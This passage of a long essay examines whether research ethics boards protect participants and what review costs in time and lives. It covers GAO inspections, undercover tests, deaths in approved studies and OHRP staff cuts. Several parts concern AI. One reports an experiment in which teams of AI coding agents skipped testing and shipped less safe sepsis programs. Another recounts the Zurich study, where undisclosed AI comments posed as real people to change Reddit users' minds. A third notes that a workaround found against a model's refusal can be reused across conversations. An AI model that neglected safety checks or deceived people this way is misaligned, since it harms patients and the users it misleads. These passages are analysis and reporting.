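A different objection, which the authors raise themselves, comes from history. People who defied their peers and institutions began much of what we now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept them secret. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* discusses the authors' admission that history does not clearly support their principle.

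Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also argue that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse may have pushed them closer to the right balance. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so that discouragement may be weaker. This is plausible for science in general but less convincing for a field that already has heavy review, where another veto could make excessive caution worse. The curse justifies more checks only where its effect is stronger than the existing restraints on action.

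### Many hands

A related argument concerns people who, unlike those in Bostrom's model, do not mean well. Large wrongs have usually needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, whether or not they were official gatekeepers. A general planning a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and a company that wants to dump waste illegally needs drivers and bookkeepers.

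Suppose a scheme needs 20 people and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If one refusal stops the scheme, it has a 12 percent chance of going ahead. If machines take over 17 of the jobs, leaving three people, the chance rises to 73 percent, even though each remaining person is as likely to refuse as before.

Separate gatekeepers often provide less protection than their number suggests, because people copy one another and anyone who refuses can be replaced. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, each person who went along may have made it easier for the next to assume that the research was acceptable.

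The AI company Anthropic applies the argument to its own models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document it uses to train them. The document warns that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and citizens to comply, and that AI could remove that need. Anthropic therefore wants its Claude models to regard themselves as some of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, compares such refusals to the conscientious objection that society allows soldiers, doctors and pharmacists.

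The passage covers only part of what human cooperation used to check. It concerns concentrations of power, such as coups, election fraud and the persecution of dissidents, and so doesn't cover someone running a risky study without ethics review. Anthropic addresses other harms separately in the document, by asking Claude to weigh potential harms against benefits. Anthropic also wrote the document for its general-access models, not for all its specialised ones, and acknowledges that training may not always produce the behaviour it describes.

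Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for many people. If 20 people each have an independent 10 percent chance of refusing a request, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. If 20 copies of a model with the same 10 percent chance all respond identically, the chance of a refusal is still 10 percent. Anthropic notes that a model's errors can repeat across conversations. Uniformity would help if the model refused reliably, and one that refused 99 percent of such requests would be a better safeguard than the 20 people. But anyone who found a way around it in one conversation could use the same method in others.

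### When each checker relies on the next

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. The cognitive scientist Don Norman explains the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Backups can share a weakness, as on a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. People check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and they take more risks when they believe a backup will save them.

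All three problems can affect approval steps. For example, a researcher might leave the safety question to the ethics board, while the board assumes the funder's experts have already looked at it. Sagan describes a military case in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*. In August 2007 an American crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, believing the weapons were conventional. Nobody had checked what the missiles were, because everyone assumed someone else would. Norman suspects something similar happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down.

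Cases like these show that layers of checking can fail, but not how often, because a mistake that the second or third checker catches seldom makes the news. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows that the benefit of adding guards depends heavily on how much each new guard reduces every guard's effectiveness, which has not been measured. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then 84 percent effective, while six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead assumes that each added guard removes 15 percent of every guard's remaining effectiveness. The force's combined effectiveness then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines slowly as more are added. If each added guard removes only 5 percent, five guards are 99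 percent effective.

Nobody had published data on which curve is right. Bunn recommends measuring it in exercises with mock attackers. He also notes that having more people makes some protections possible, such as the rule that nobody may handle a nuclear weapon alone. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, though a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions.

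Psychologists call the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to one another "diffusion of responsibility." Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured a counterpart in AI systems in *Aligning AI Teams*. They had AI agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both, so they had to choose between safety and savings. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

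Teams of agents built less safe programs than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss sick patients or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the single agents' 24-point advantage across all five models.

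Adding reviewers did not reliably help. In some versions of the experiment, a coding agent could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it, and some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but the teams still fell short. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This supports the explanation better than the statistics do, because the researchers changed who was responsible and then saw the results improve.

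The finding has limits. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly. The agents were also colleagues working towards a shared goal, whereas an ethics board is independent of the researchers it reviews.

The experiment suggests that gatekeepers who each examine only one part of a plan may all approve it even when the whole is dangerous. Suppose a hospital study would enroll very ill patients. The radiation committee approves the scans, the privacy office approves the data storage, and the finance office approves the payments. Each decision may be correct, yet nobody has asked whether patients this ill should be in the study at all. An ethics board that reads the entire protocol is responsible for asking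 that. In a third set of tests, where agents wrote consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues tried something close to such a board, an ethics lead who was outside the normal chain of command and had authority over the team. With one older model, Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored higher on ethics with this lead than those of an agent working alone.

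## Do ethics boards protect research participants?

Ethics boards probably prevent some harm, but nobody has measured how much. No published study appears to have compared reviewed research with similar unreviewed research and counted the people hurt in each. The evidence is indirect and comes from inspections of boards' records, an undercover test, studies of consent forms, and investigations of approved studies in which participants died.

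### What a test would have to show

An ethics board protects research participants if they suffer fewer or less serious harms than they would have without review. Harms include deception and loss of privacy as well as injury.

Comparing injury rates is not enough to show whether ethics boards protect participants, because other things protect them too. Suppose serious injuries occur in 2 of every 1,000 studies at a hospital with an ethics board and in 4 of every 1,000 at a clinic without one. The difference may be due to the board or to better nurses at the hospital. In its 2023 report, GAO gives this as one reason boards' effectiveness is hard to measure.

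An injury doesn't prove that a board made a mistake. A cancer drug may kill some patients in a trial even though the board judged the risk correctly and the patients understood it.

People can also disagree about whether a study did harm at all. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites took part in a trial called SUPPORT, which randomly assigned premature babies to a lower or higher level of oxygen, both within accepted guidelines. The babies on less oxygen were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services, decided that the consent forms had not properly described these risks. An ethics board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had approved the forms.

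The parents should have had that information. It is much less clear that the trial made their babies less safe, since a doctor treating a baby outside the trial could have chosen either oxygen level. The American Academy of Pediatrics later changed its guidelines to favour more oxygen because of the results. A researcher counting the harms that ethics review failed to prevent would have to decide whether to include the deaths or only the missing information.

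### Attempts to find a measure

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011), covers 43 studies of American boards. The studies looked at topics such as who sat on the boards, how long reviews took and how differently boards treated the same proposal. None tested whether review made participants safer. GAO cites this review and three others, including Stuart Nicholls and colleagues (2015) and Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues (2020), as evidence that no validated measure of protection exists.

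Officials have known about the gap for decades. The HHS inspector general recommended work on performance measures in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. While revising the Common Rule, agencies considered requiring researchers to report injuries and other medical problems to one national database, which OHRP officials thought might allow comparisons between boards. The agencies dropped the idea after many commenters objected that reports from such different studies would not support general conclusions. A board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews questionnaires, however careful it is.

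In 2018, specialists in research ethics and oversight formed the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) to develop better measures. In its 2023 report, GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness and adopt them where appropriate.

HHS put the problem to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections. The committee's reply, SACHRP (2023), uses a definition from Lynch and colleagues, in which a good board has well-trained members with the right expertise who deliberate carefully, in ways that promote protection without burdening researchers too much. The definition describes how a board should work, so a board could meet it without preventing any injuries if the researchers who came to it were already careful.

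The committee and GAO discussed several possible measures. Each would reveal something useful, but none would show how much harm a board prevents.

| Measure | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Whether the board follows the rules | Whether following them makes anyone safer |
| Training and accreditation | Whether members have the right knowledge and procedures | Whether they have time to use them |
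| Audits of meetings by other experts | Whether members discuss the important issues | Dangers that the auditors also overlook |
| Mock applications | Whether the board notices known flaws | Plans that researchers drop because they expect review |
| Surveys of participants | Whether people felt informed and respected | How much of that was due to the board |

SACHRP acknowledged that existing standards such as inspections and accreditation are only proxies. It also warned that boards might neglect other work to score well on a measure, as schools do when they teach to a test. Disagreement between boards is hard to interpret. The committee considers it legitimate for two boards to reach different decisions about the same study because one gives more weight to participants' freedom to accept a risk.

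The committee reported that the kinds of abuse that led to ethics review appear, anecdotally, to have ended or become less common. It was unsure how much boards contributed to this change, because researchers are also better educated now and medicine is more open. It noted that these causes are difficult to separate without a randomised trial or something similar.

OHRP and the FDA held a public meeting in October 2024 where experts discussed four ways to measure effectiveness. GAO has since closed its recommendation as implemented because the agencies consulted widely, although HHS adopted no new measure.

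### What inspectors check

Without a direct measure of protection, the government inspects boards to see whether they follow the rules. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA carried out 1,599 inspections, about 133 a year, according to GAO. OHRP carried out 88, about seven a year. Each year it inspected fewer than 1 percent of the boards it oversees.

The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4 percent of its inspections, while OHRP found that boards had broken the rules in 52 percent of its 29 routine inspections. These figures are not directly comparable, because the FDA figure covers only the most serious category. OHRP inspections are also much more thorough, with 8 to 10 people examining 30 to 50 studies and watching the board at work, while an FDA inspection covers up to three research plans. Lighter inspections may therefore miss many violations.

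Even a perfect inspection record would be little evidence that a board keeps participants safe. When the FDA sent boards formal warnings or imposed restrictions, the most common problems were poor minutes and missing written procedures. Some of OHRP's findings were more directly about protecting participants, such as finding that a board had approved a study without enough information about its risks. SACHRP notes that inspectors seldom conclude that a board misjudged whether a study's benefits justified its risks, which is the hardest part of the board's job and probably the most important.

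The agencies also had poor information for choosing which boards to inspect. They consider the number of studies a board handles, but GAO found that some organisations had misreported this number. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total for each one, which made each board look far busier than it was.

Some policymakers worry that independent boards, which are often commercial, have a financial reason to approve studies. The FDA took official action after 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent overall. The difference is consistent with this worry but too small to confirm it. When the FDA later reviewed its programme, it found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. GAO reports that the agency now plans to inspect each independent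 board at least once every five years.

GAO was more optimistic in 1996, when it credited boards and federal agencies with deterring abuse. It argued that detecting harm to participants shows that abuses can occur but also suggests that oversight is working. However, GAO could also have taken a fall in detected abuses as a sign of success, so the number of abuses detected cannot show whether oversight works.

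### A fake device and a fake board

GAO's undercover test in 2009 came closer to measuring protection directly. Investigators submitted a fake trial to three boards, and one approved it. The invented device, supposedly for helping women heal after surgery, resembled several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators also forged a medical licence and a CV for the lead researcher.

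The two boards that objected did useful work. One asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. The investigators could not answer the boards' comments and gave up. A member of one of these boards later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board", according to GAO.

The third board approved the trial after minor edits. The investigators had falsely told it that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. The board did not check this claim, though a search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance. This was an empty approval, meaning one given without checking what the step exists to check. Accepting a false claim about the main evidence of safety cannot be excused as a reasonable difference over how to balance risk and benefit.

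The test cannot show how often this happens. Even if the three boards had been a random sample, one failure in three attempts means the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork, which may be laxer than most, although a dishonest company would probably choose the same ones.

In a second part of the test, GAO set up a fake ethics board that used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved it without registering with any federal agency.

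GAO registered the board with HHS anyway. It then named this board in an application for its fake device company, and HHS approved the company's assurance, which would have let the company apply for federal research money. HHS officials said they did not check whether the information in these applications was true. GAO reports that after the test, the board that had approved the fake trial agreed to take on no new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. OHRP added a notice to its website saying that registration does not mean OHRP has assessed a board's competence.

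The two refusals are some of the best evidence that boards protect people, since both recognised a dangerous plan and blocked it.

### What boards change in consent forms

Boards spend much of their effort on consent forms. In *The Effects of Local Review on Informed Consent Documents from a Multicenter Clinical Trials Consortium* (2003), William Burman and colleagues followed two tuberculosis studies as the boards at 25 sites reviewed them. The boards changed nothing in the research plans but made a median of about 46 changes to each consent form. Around 85 percent of these changes affected the wording but not the meaning. Some introduced errors, and on average the forms became harder to read.

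The result applies mainly to repeated review. A central board had already approved the forms, so the local boards had less to improve. The first board to see a badly written form might do much more good.

In another 2003 study, *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability*, Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues looked at the websites of 114 American medical schools. Many of the schools' ethics boards set a maximum reading level for consent forms and supplied sample text for researchers to copy. On average, the sample text was 2.8 school grades harder than the board's own standard allowed.

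Both studies are more than twenty years old, and neither tested what participants understood. A form that is hard to read can still protect someone if a nurse explains it well. These findings are a reason to doubt that the number of changes a board requires is a good measure of protection, but they do not show that reviewing consent forms is worthless.

### Approved studies that went wrong

Investigations of deaths in approved studies can show how protection fails, but the deaths cannot be used to estimate how often boards fail. More than 38,000 people took part in the trials behind the 50 new treatments that one FDA centre approved in 2021, according to GAO, and most such trials never make the news.

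Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and medication. The researchers infused him with a modified virus carrying a working gene, and four days later he died of a massive inflammatory reaction. According to The National Memo's *RFK Jr. Rips Away Protection Of Human Subjects In Medical Trials*, the lead researcher had a stake in the company sponsoring the trial.

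FDA inspectors found that the team had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants. They also found that Gelsinger's blood ammonia was above the study plan's limit when he received the treatment, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after similar treatment. The researchers later settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing. If the inspectors were right, the ammonia limit in the approved plan could have kept Gelsinger out of the trial, but the researchers did not follow it. The reviewers depended on the researchers to tell them about earlier side effects, so they could not act on those effects until they were reported.

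Ellen Roche's death in 2001 raised more doubts about the review itself. Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered for a study of how the lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled a drug called hexamethonium, developed severe lung damage and died about a month later. The researcher's literature search had missed reports from the 1950s linking the drug to lung damage, and the board had not insisted on better evidence that the drug was safe to inhale. The consent form called hexamethonium a medication and did not mention that the FDA had not approved it for inhalation.

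The researcher had not told the board that an earlier volunteer had developed a cough. OHRP also found that the board discussed few new studies individually at its meetings. The office briefly suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins. A closer reading might have saved Roche, because the old reports were in the published literature.

A third death suggests that some boards had trouble both approving studies and supervising them. In 2002 a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of symptoms that included fever and kidney failure. The drug's label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly left a man with no American medical licence in charge of the trial. According to GAO, the FDA concluded that the board had repeatedly broken the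 rules and had not supervised the trial adequately.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

At the University of Zurich, a committee saw the main problems with a study in advance but had no power to stop it. Researchers there tested how well AI could change people's minds on "Change My View", a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For about four months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another AI model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

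The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards, and they made it public in April 2025.

The university then told journalists that the ethics committee of its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the project in April 2024 and considered this part of it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. But the university said that the committee's assessments were recommendations with no legal force and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. The researchers went ahead without telling the users and broke the forum's rules.

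According to the moderators, the researchers also changed their plan without going back to the committee, switching from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each user. American researchers covered by the Common Rule would have needed their board's approval before making such a change.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially declined to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks minimal. After the public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

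A committee with a veto might have prevented the experiment, but it might also have approved it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), American boards can approve research without participants' consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, skipping consent would not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research would not be practicable otherwise. The Zurich researchers could have argued that people behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI. A board would then have had to decide whether deceiving people about who was arguing with them, sometimes with invented stories of trauma, posed only minimal risk. The university's first reply to the moderators suggests that some reviewers would have said yes.

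The experiment did no documented physical harm, but following the committee's advice would have prevented most of what users objected to. The review failed to protect them because the researchers did not need the committee's approval.

### Federal oversight since 2025

When an ethics board fails in the United States, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) can step in. In 2021 OHRP received a report that a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute had died by suicide. It investigated and found problems well beyond that study, including failures in how the institute's board reviewed research, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. OHRP halted all clinical research there that was funded by the Department of Health and Human Services. The case took up 60 to 70 percent of the compliance division's time.

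PureSource News, a news summary site, reports that OHRP has lost more than half its staff since February 2025 and has 10 employees left. Advisers had recommended at least 42 employees when the office opened in 2000. HHS has also dissolved the advisory committee that answered GAO's recommendation. The psychiatric institute resumed its research in 2024 under an agreement that called for a federal site visit within a year, but the visit has not taken place.

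The office's director, Molly Klote, lost the job in July 2025 after six months. Klote had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a staff member to study parts of the revised Common Rule, according to *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025).

OHRP's *DCO Activity Data* shows that its compliance division had 10 to 12 active cases in each quarter of fiscal 2024. By the first quarter of fiscal 2026 it had three, and none was a routine check. Over the preceding year, complaints about research on people had risen from 25 a quarter to 47. With complaints rising and half the staff gone, the drop in cases is more likely to reflect a lack of investigators than better behavior by boards, though OHRP can also settle some complaints without opening a case. GAO notes that OHRP has blamed staff cuts for slow progress on GAO's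 other recommendations.

HHS maintains that the office "remains fully engaged and capable". The office is still doing some work. OHRP's *April/May Newsletter* (2026) describes training sessions and a simpler form for institutions' assurances. The FDA, which does far more inspections, plans to use remote checks and is exploring AI tools to cover more boards.

According to HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, the department is also considering a revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more low-risk research from review. In September 2026 the journalist Allison Gill still described the revision as forthcoming, and in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) she opposes it on the grounds that it would weaken protection.

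The FDA wants a single board to review each study that takes place at several sites. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), this is part of a programme HHS announced in June 2026 to speed up clinical trials, and most of the programme consists of proposals. HHS also announced plans for discussions on reforming ethics boards, but had not yet set a date for them.

So HHS is considering less review without knowing how much protection current review provides. The changes might be harmless, especially for questionnaires and other low-risk research. But if they did cause harm, a smaller OHRP would be less likely to notice.

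### How to test whether review prevents harm

Defenders of ethics boards can reply that the news reports failures, while no one sees the harm that boards prevent. A board that prevented nothing could make the same argument. Researchers could get better evidence without leaving anyone in danger.

The most direct test would randomly assign studies to review or no review. This would be unethical for risky drug trials, but it might be acceptable for low-risk studies that some universities review even though the law exempts them. Such a university could stop reviewing a randomly chosen half of these studies.

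Serious harm in such studies is rare, so it is hard to test whether review prevents it. Suppose it occurs in 1 in 1,000 unreviewed studies and review cuts the rate by half. Researchers would need about 47,000 studies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would do better to measure something more common, such as whether participants understand that they can leave. If 30 percent of people in unreviewed studies misunderstood this and review reduced the figure to 20 percent, about 290 people in each group would be enough. The number would be larger in practice, because people in the same study tend to receive the same explanation. Such a trial would test whether review improves consent, but not whether it prevents deaths.

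Testing deterrence requires a different study design, because deterrence affects plans before a board sees them. Experimenters could randomly tell researchers planning a study that either a full board or one administrator would review it. Independent experts would then rate the risks in the drafts without knowing which message each researcher had received. If expecting a full review deters dangerous ideas, drafts in that group should be safer. Every draft could still go to a full board before anyone enrolled, so participants would lose no protection. An ethics board would have to approve temporarily misleading the researchers.

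A larger version of GAO's undercover test could measure how often boards miss known dangers. Investigators would send applications with planted flaws to 100 randomly chosen boards. They would also send sound applications to see how often boards object needlessly. If a third of the boards missed a flaw, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points. The boards would have to agree to receive test applications at some point, which might make them more careful than usual.

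Researchers can also study changes in the rules. When the United States suddenly exempted smaller mergers from advance notice, an economist used the change to measure how much the requirement had deterred companies. A wider exemption from the Common Rule could help measure the deterrent effect of ethics review, if researchers compared newly exempt studies with similar ones that still needed approval.

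They would have to start collecting data before the change. OHRP learns of many problems from reports that institutions must file about research covered by the rules. Once a study is exempt, that duty generally ends, so reported harm could fall even if actual harm rose. Surveying participants in both groups, before and after the change, would avoid this problem.

The move to a single board for each study could show whether extra boards catch dangers that the first one missed. Federally funded studies at several sites in the United States have generally had to use a single board since 2020, while many privately funded drug trials have not. If the FDA's proposal takes effect, researchers could compare the two groups before and after the private trials switch to a single board. Records of what the second, third and fourth boards objected to would be especially useful, because they would show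 whether those boards found new dangers or mostly changed the wording of consent forms.

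## What ethics review costs in time, money and lives

Ethics boards may prevent harm, but institutions have to pay for staff and fees, and researchers have to wait for approval. Boards may also require changes that make a study less useful, and some researchers give up or never apply. Critics argue that review also leads to deaths, because patients die waiting for a treatment that an earlier study would have shown to work.

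### Staff and fees

Few people have counted the direct costs. Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) write in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* that nobody knows what ethics review costs in Europe. They cite an American estimate of $107,544 for a single trial, $82,610 in board fees and $24,934 in labour. That trial ran at many sites with local review, so one board's review of one study should cost far less.

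Saving on staff can make researchers wait longer. At the University of California, San Diego, new applications per full-time employee rose from 69 in 2013 to 72 in 2016, while the median time staff took with an application before passing it to the committee rose from 13 days to 25. Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues, who report these figures in *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* (2018), blame the workload. Queues can grow quickly once staff are fully occupied, but a 4 percent rise in applications per employee seems too small to explain by itself why the time nearly doubled.

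### How long boards take

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 drug and device trials at five University of California campuses, which all work under the same university policies. Side reviews by other offices made a large difference to approval times. One such review is the "coverage analysis", in which billing staff decide which of a trial's costs the hospital may charge to insurers. At three campuses, 15 percent of trials needed three or more side reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days.

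Three of the 15 committees took a median of 57 days to complete their part of the review, compared with 28.5 days for the other 12.

The sample includes only trials that a board both received and approved in 2014, so it leaves out the slowest cases, such as a trial submitted in September and still waiting in January. This may partly explain why the median fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Caligiuri and colleagues did not measure the quality of the reviews, and they caution that delay is appropriate when a plan needs revision.

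Timmers and colleagues could compare boards more directly because every board reviewed the same plan, for a brain injury study that collected data, blood samples and scans but did not test a treatment. No board rejected the study, but the median hospital across 18 countries waited 114 days for all the approvals it needed. Waits ranged from one day at the hospitals in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at one in Britain. (The 535-day figure comes from the paper's results; its discussion puts the longest wait at "nearly one year".)

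Differences this large seem unlikely to reflect differences in risk to patients, so either the fastest boards missed something or the slowest process wasted time. In Norway and Denmark, researchers took about two-thirds of the period before national approval to answer the board's questions, whereas in France the board accounted for 95 percent of it.

Repeated review added to the wait. The median was 98 days in countries where one central approval covered every hospital, and 189 days where other hospitals also needed a full local review. Countries that relied only on local boards were the fastest, at 50 days, but only ten of their hospitals had usable dates.

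Review boards can approve low-risk work quickly. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a study in which nurses at 14 American hospitals noted on pocket cards what went wrong during their shifts. The boards took an average of 14 business days to approve it. The hospitals' researchers took 45 business days to submit the application and another 30 after approval to start, so the boards accounted for about 16 percent of the total time.

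The network running the study had supplied ready-made forms, which probably helped. Thirteen of the 14 boards carried out their own review, and none required a revision. But the boards did consider whether supervisors might pressure nurses to take part, and the researchers worked with the boards to keep supervisors out of the consent process.

### The figures of 216 and 784 days

In 2026, Joshua Pearce of Western University in Canada started a dispute by arguing that slow ethics review leads to deaths. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (Pearce, 2026) cites much longer delays, with medians of 216 and 784 days, as evidence that ethics boards are slow. Both figures are accurate but include a lot of time that the boards did not control.

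The 784 days come from *Regulatory delays in a multinational clinical stroke trial* (de Jonge, Reinink and colleagues, 2021). The trial tested whether cheap, long-established drugs such as paracetamol could prevent complications after a stroke. The delay was measured from the first submission to an authority until a hospital was ready to recruit patients. National ethics committees took a median of 87 days, about 11 percent of the total, though this share is approximate because some steps overlapped. Contracts with individual hospitals took 194 days, and contracts with the institutions coordinating the trial in each country took 201. In Hungary, the slowest country, the ethics committee also took 87 days, while the coordinating contract took 768. De Jonge and colleagues admit that they and their partners may have caused some of the delay.

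The 216 days come from a trial involving trauma patients, who are often too badly injured to consent and whose relatives may not arrive in time. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* explains that US rules allow such research without consent if the researchers first consult the community and publicise the study. Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues (2025) counted the days from the first planning call at each of 62 hospitals to approval by a central board in *Analysis of time to regulatory approval in an exception from informed consent*. A median of 79 days passed before the hospital's social media campaign began, and the campaign had to run for at least two months. Very roughly, that leaves 77 days for writing the report and the board's decision.

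Critics can fairly count the campaign as a cost of the ethics rules, but a faster board could not have shortened it. An earlier trauma trial enrolled patients without prior consent, and two boards approved it in 25 and 24 days, according to *Feasibility and experience of using exception from informed consent*.

Speeding up one step may not help if another takes longer. *Implementation process of a large multicenter study in trauma* (Turgeon, 2015) reports that at 17 Canadian trauma centres, ethics approval took an average of 17.5 weeks, while agreements about data and money took 28.6. The centres began screening patients after about 33 weeks, so the two processes must have overlapped, and an instant decision by the ethics board might have saved little time. Caligiuri and colleagues cite an earlier study of 218 cancer trials in which board approval accounted for less than a quarter of the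 time needed to start.

*Assessing site performance in the Altair study, a multinational clinical trial* (Berthon-Jones, Courtney-Vega and colleagues, 2015) reports on an HIV trial at 36 sites. The median time was 182 days to ethics and regulatory approval and 250 days to the opening of a site. The 182-day figure covers both ethics boards and drug regulators.

### Studies that become weaker or never start

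A board's conditions can make a study less informative. Kingston University's committee barred interviews with the university's own students, which reduced a project on sex work to an opinion survey. Morris and colleagues report that the board at Rutgers University regularly tells social scientists to stop recruiting once they reach their planned number of participants. A larger sample would usually give a more precise answer. Such limits have a scientific purpose, since a researcher who keeps recruiting until the result looks right can mislead readers, but that purpose has little to do with protecting participants.

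Review can also produce consent forms that serve participants badly. Undark (2024) describes a patient who received a 23-page form that a commercial board had approved. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman told the magazine that these forms give anxious patients too much information, and that drug companies and universities often want them to be legal documents. So the board may not be the main reason the forms are long.

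Some studies are abandoned while researchers wait for approval. Peggy Mason, one of Morris's co-authors, wanted to test whether being struck by lightning permanently changes how nerves conduct signals. A group of students had been struck on a hiking trip and would be on campus only for a limited time. Approval never came, and Mason's team gave up. At San Diego, researchers withdrew 9 applications to the board in 2013 and 43 in 2014. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute the increase largely to companies' deadlines passing. Contract delays may have contributed, since the number of withdrawn contracts also rose, from 23 to 68.

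Some researchers never apply for ethics approval. Honeycutt and Weiss argue in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* that boards can suppress research on unpopular subjects. A social scientist who expects months of argument over a questionnaire about race or politics may choose an easier topic. Nobody knows how often this happens, or how many dangerous studies boards deter, because in both cases there is no application to count.

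### How to estimate deaths from delay

In 2011 Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a method for estimating these deaths in the *Journal of Internal Medicine*. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, summarised their argument as "Bioethics kills people". The method starts with research that led to a life-saving treatment. It multiplies the number of lives the treatment saves in a year by the length of the delay that review caused:

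Deaths from delay = lives saved per year × days of delay ÷ 365

Suppose a new treatment would save 2,000 lives a year. If ethics review delays the trial by 60 days, and doctors therefore start using the treatment 60 days later, about 329 people die who would have lived. Even decades of later use would not make up for that delay.

This calculation assumes a treatment that turned out to work. When a board receives a plan, nobody knows whether the treatment will work, and the researchers may also be waiting for a contract. Suppose the trial has a 30 percent chance of success and review is what delays it half the time. The expected loss is then 2,000 × (60 ÷ 365) × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 49 lives.

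Even this may be too high. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* covers large heart disease trials, in which 49.6 percent of sites signed their contract before they had regulatory approval, as in the example. At those sites, approval came a median of only 30 days after the contract. Faster approval could have saved the typical one at most 30 days, because beyond that it would have been waiting for the contract.

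| Assumptions, each added to those above | Expected deaths from delay |
|---|---|
| The treatment works and review causes the whole 60-day delay | 329 |
| The trial has only a 30% chance of success | 99 |
| Review is the bottleneck half the time | 49 |
| When it is the bottleneck, faster review would save 30 days | 25 |

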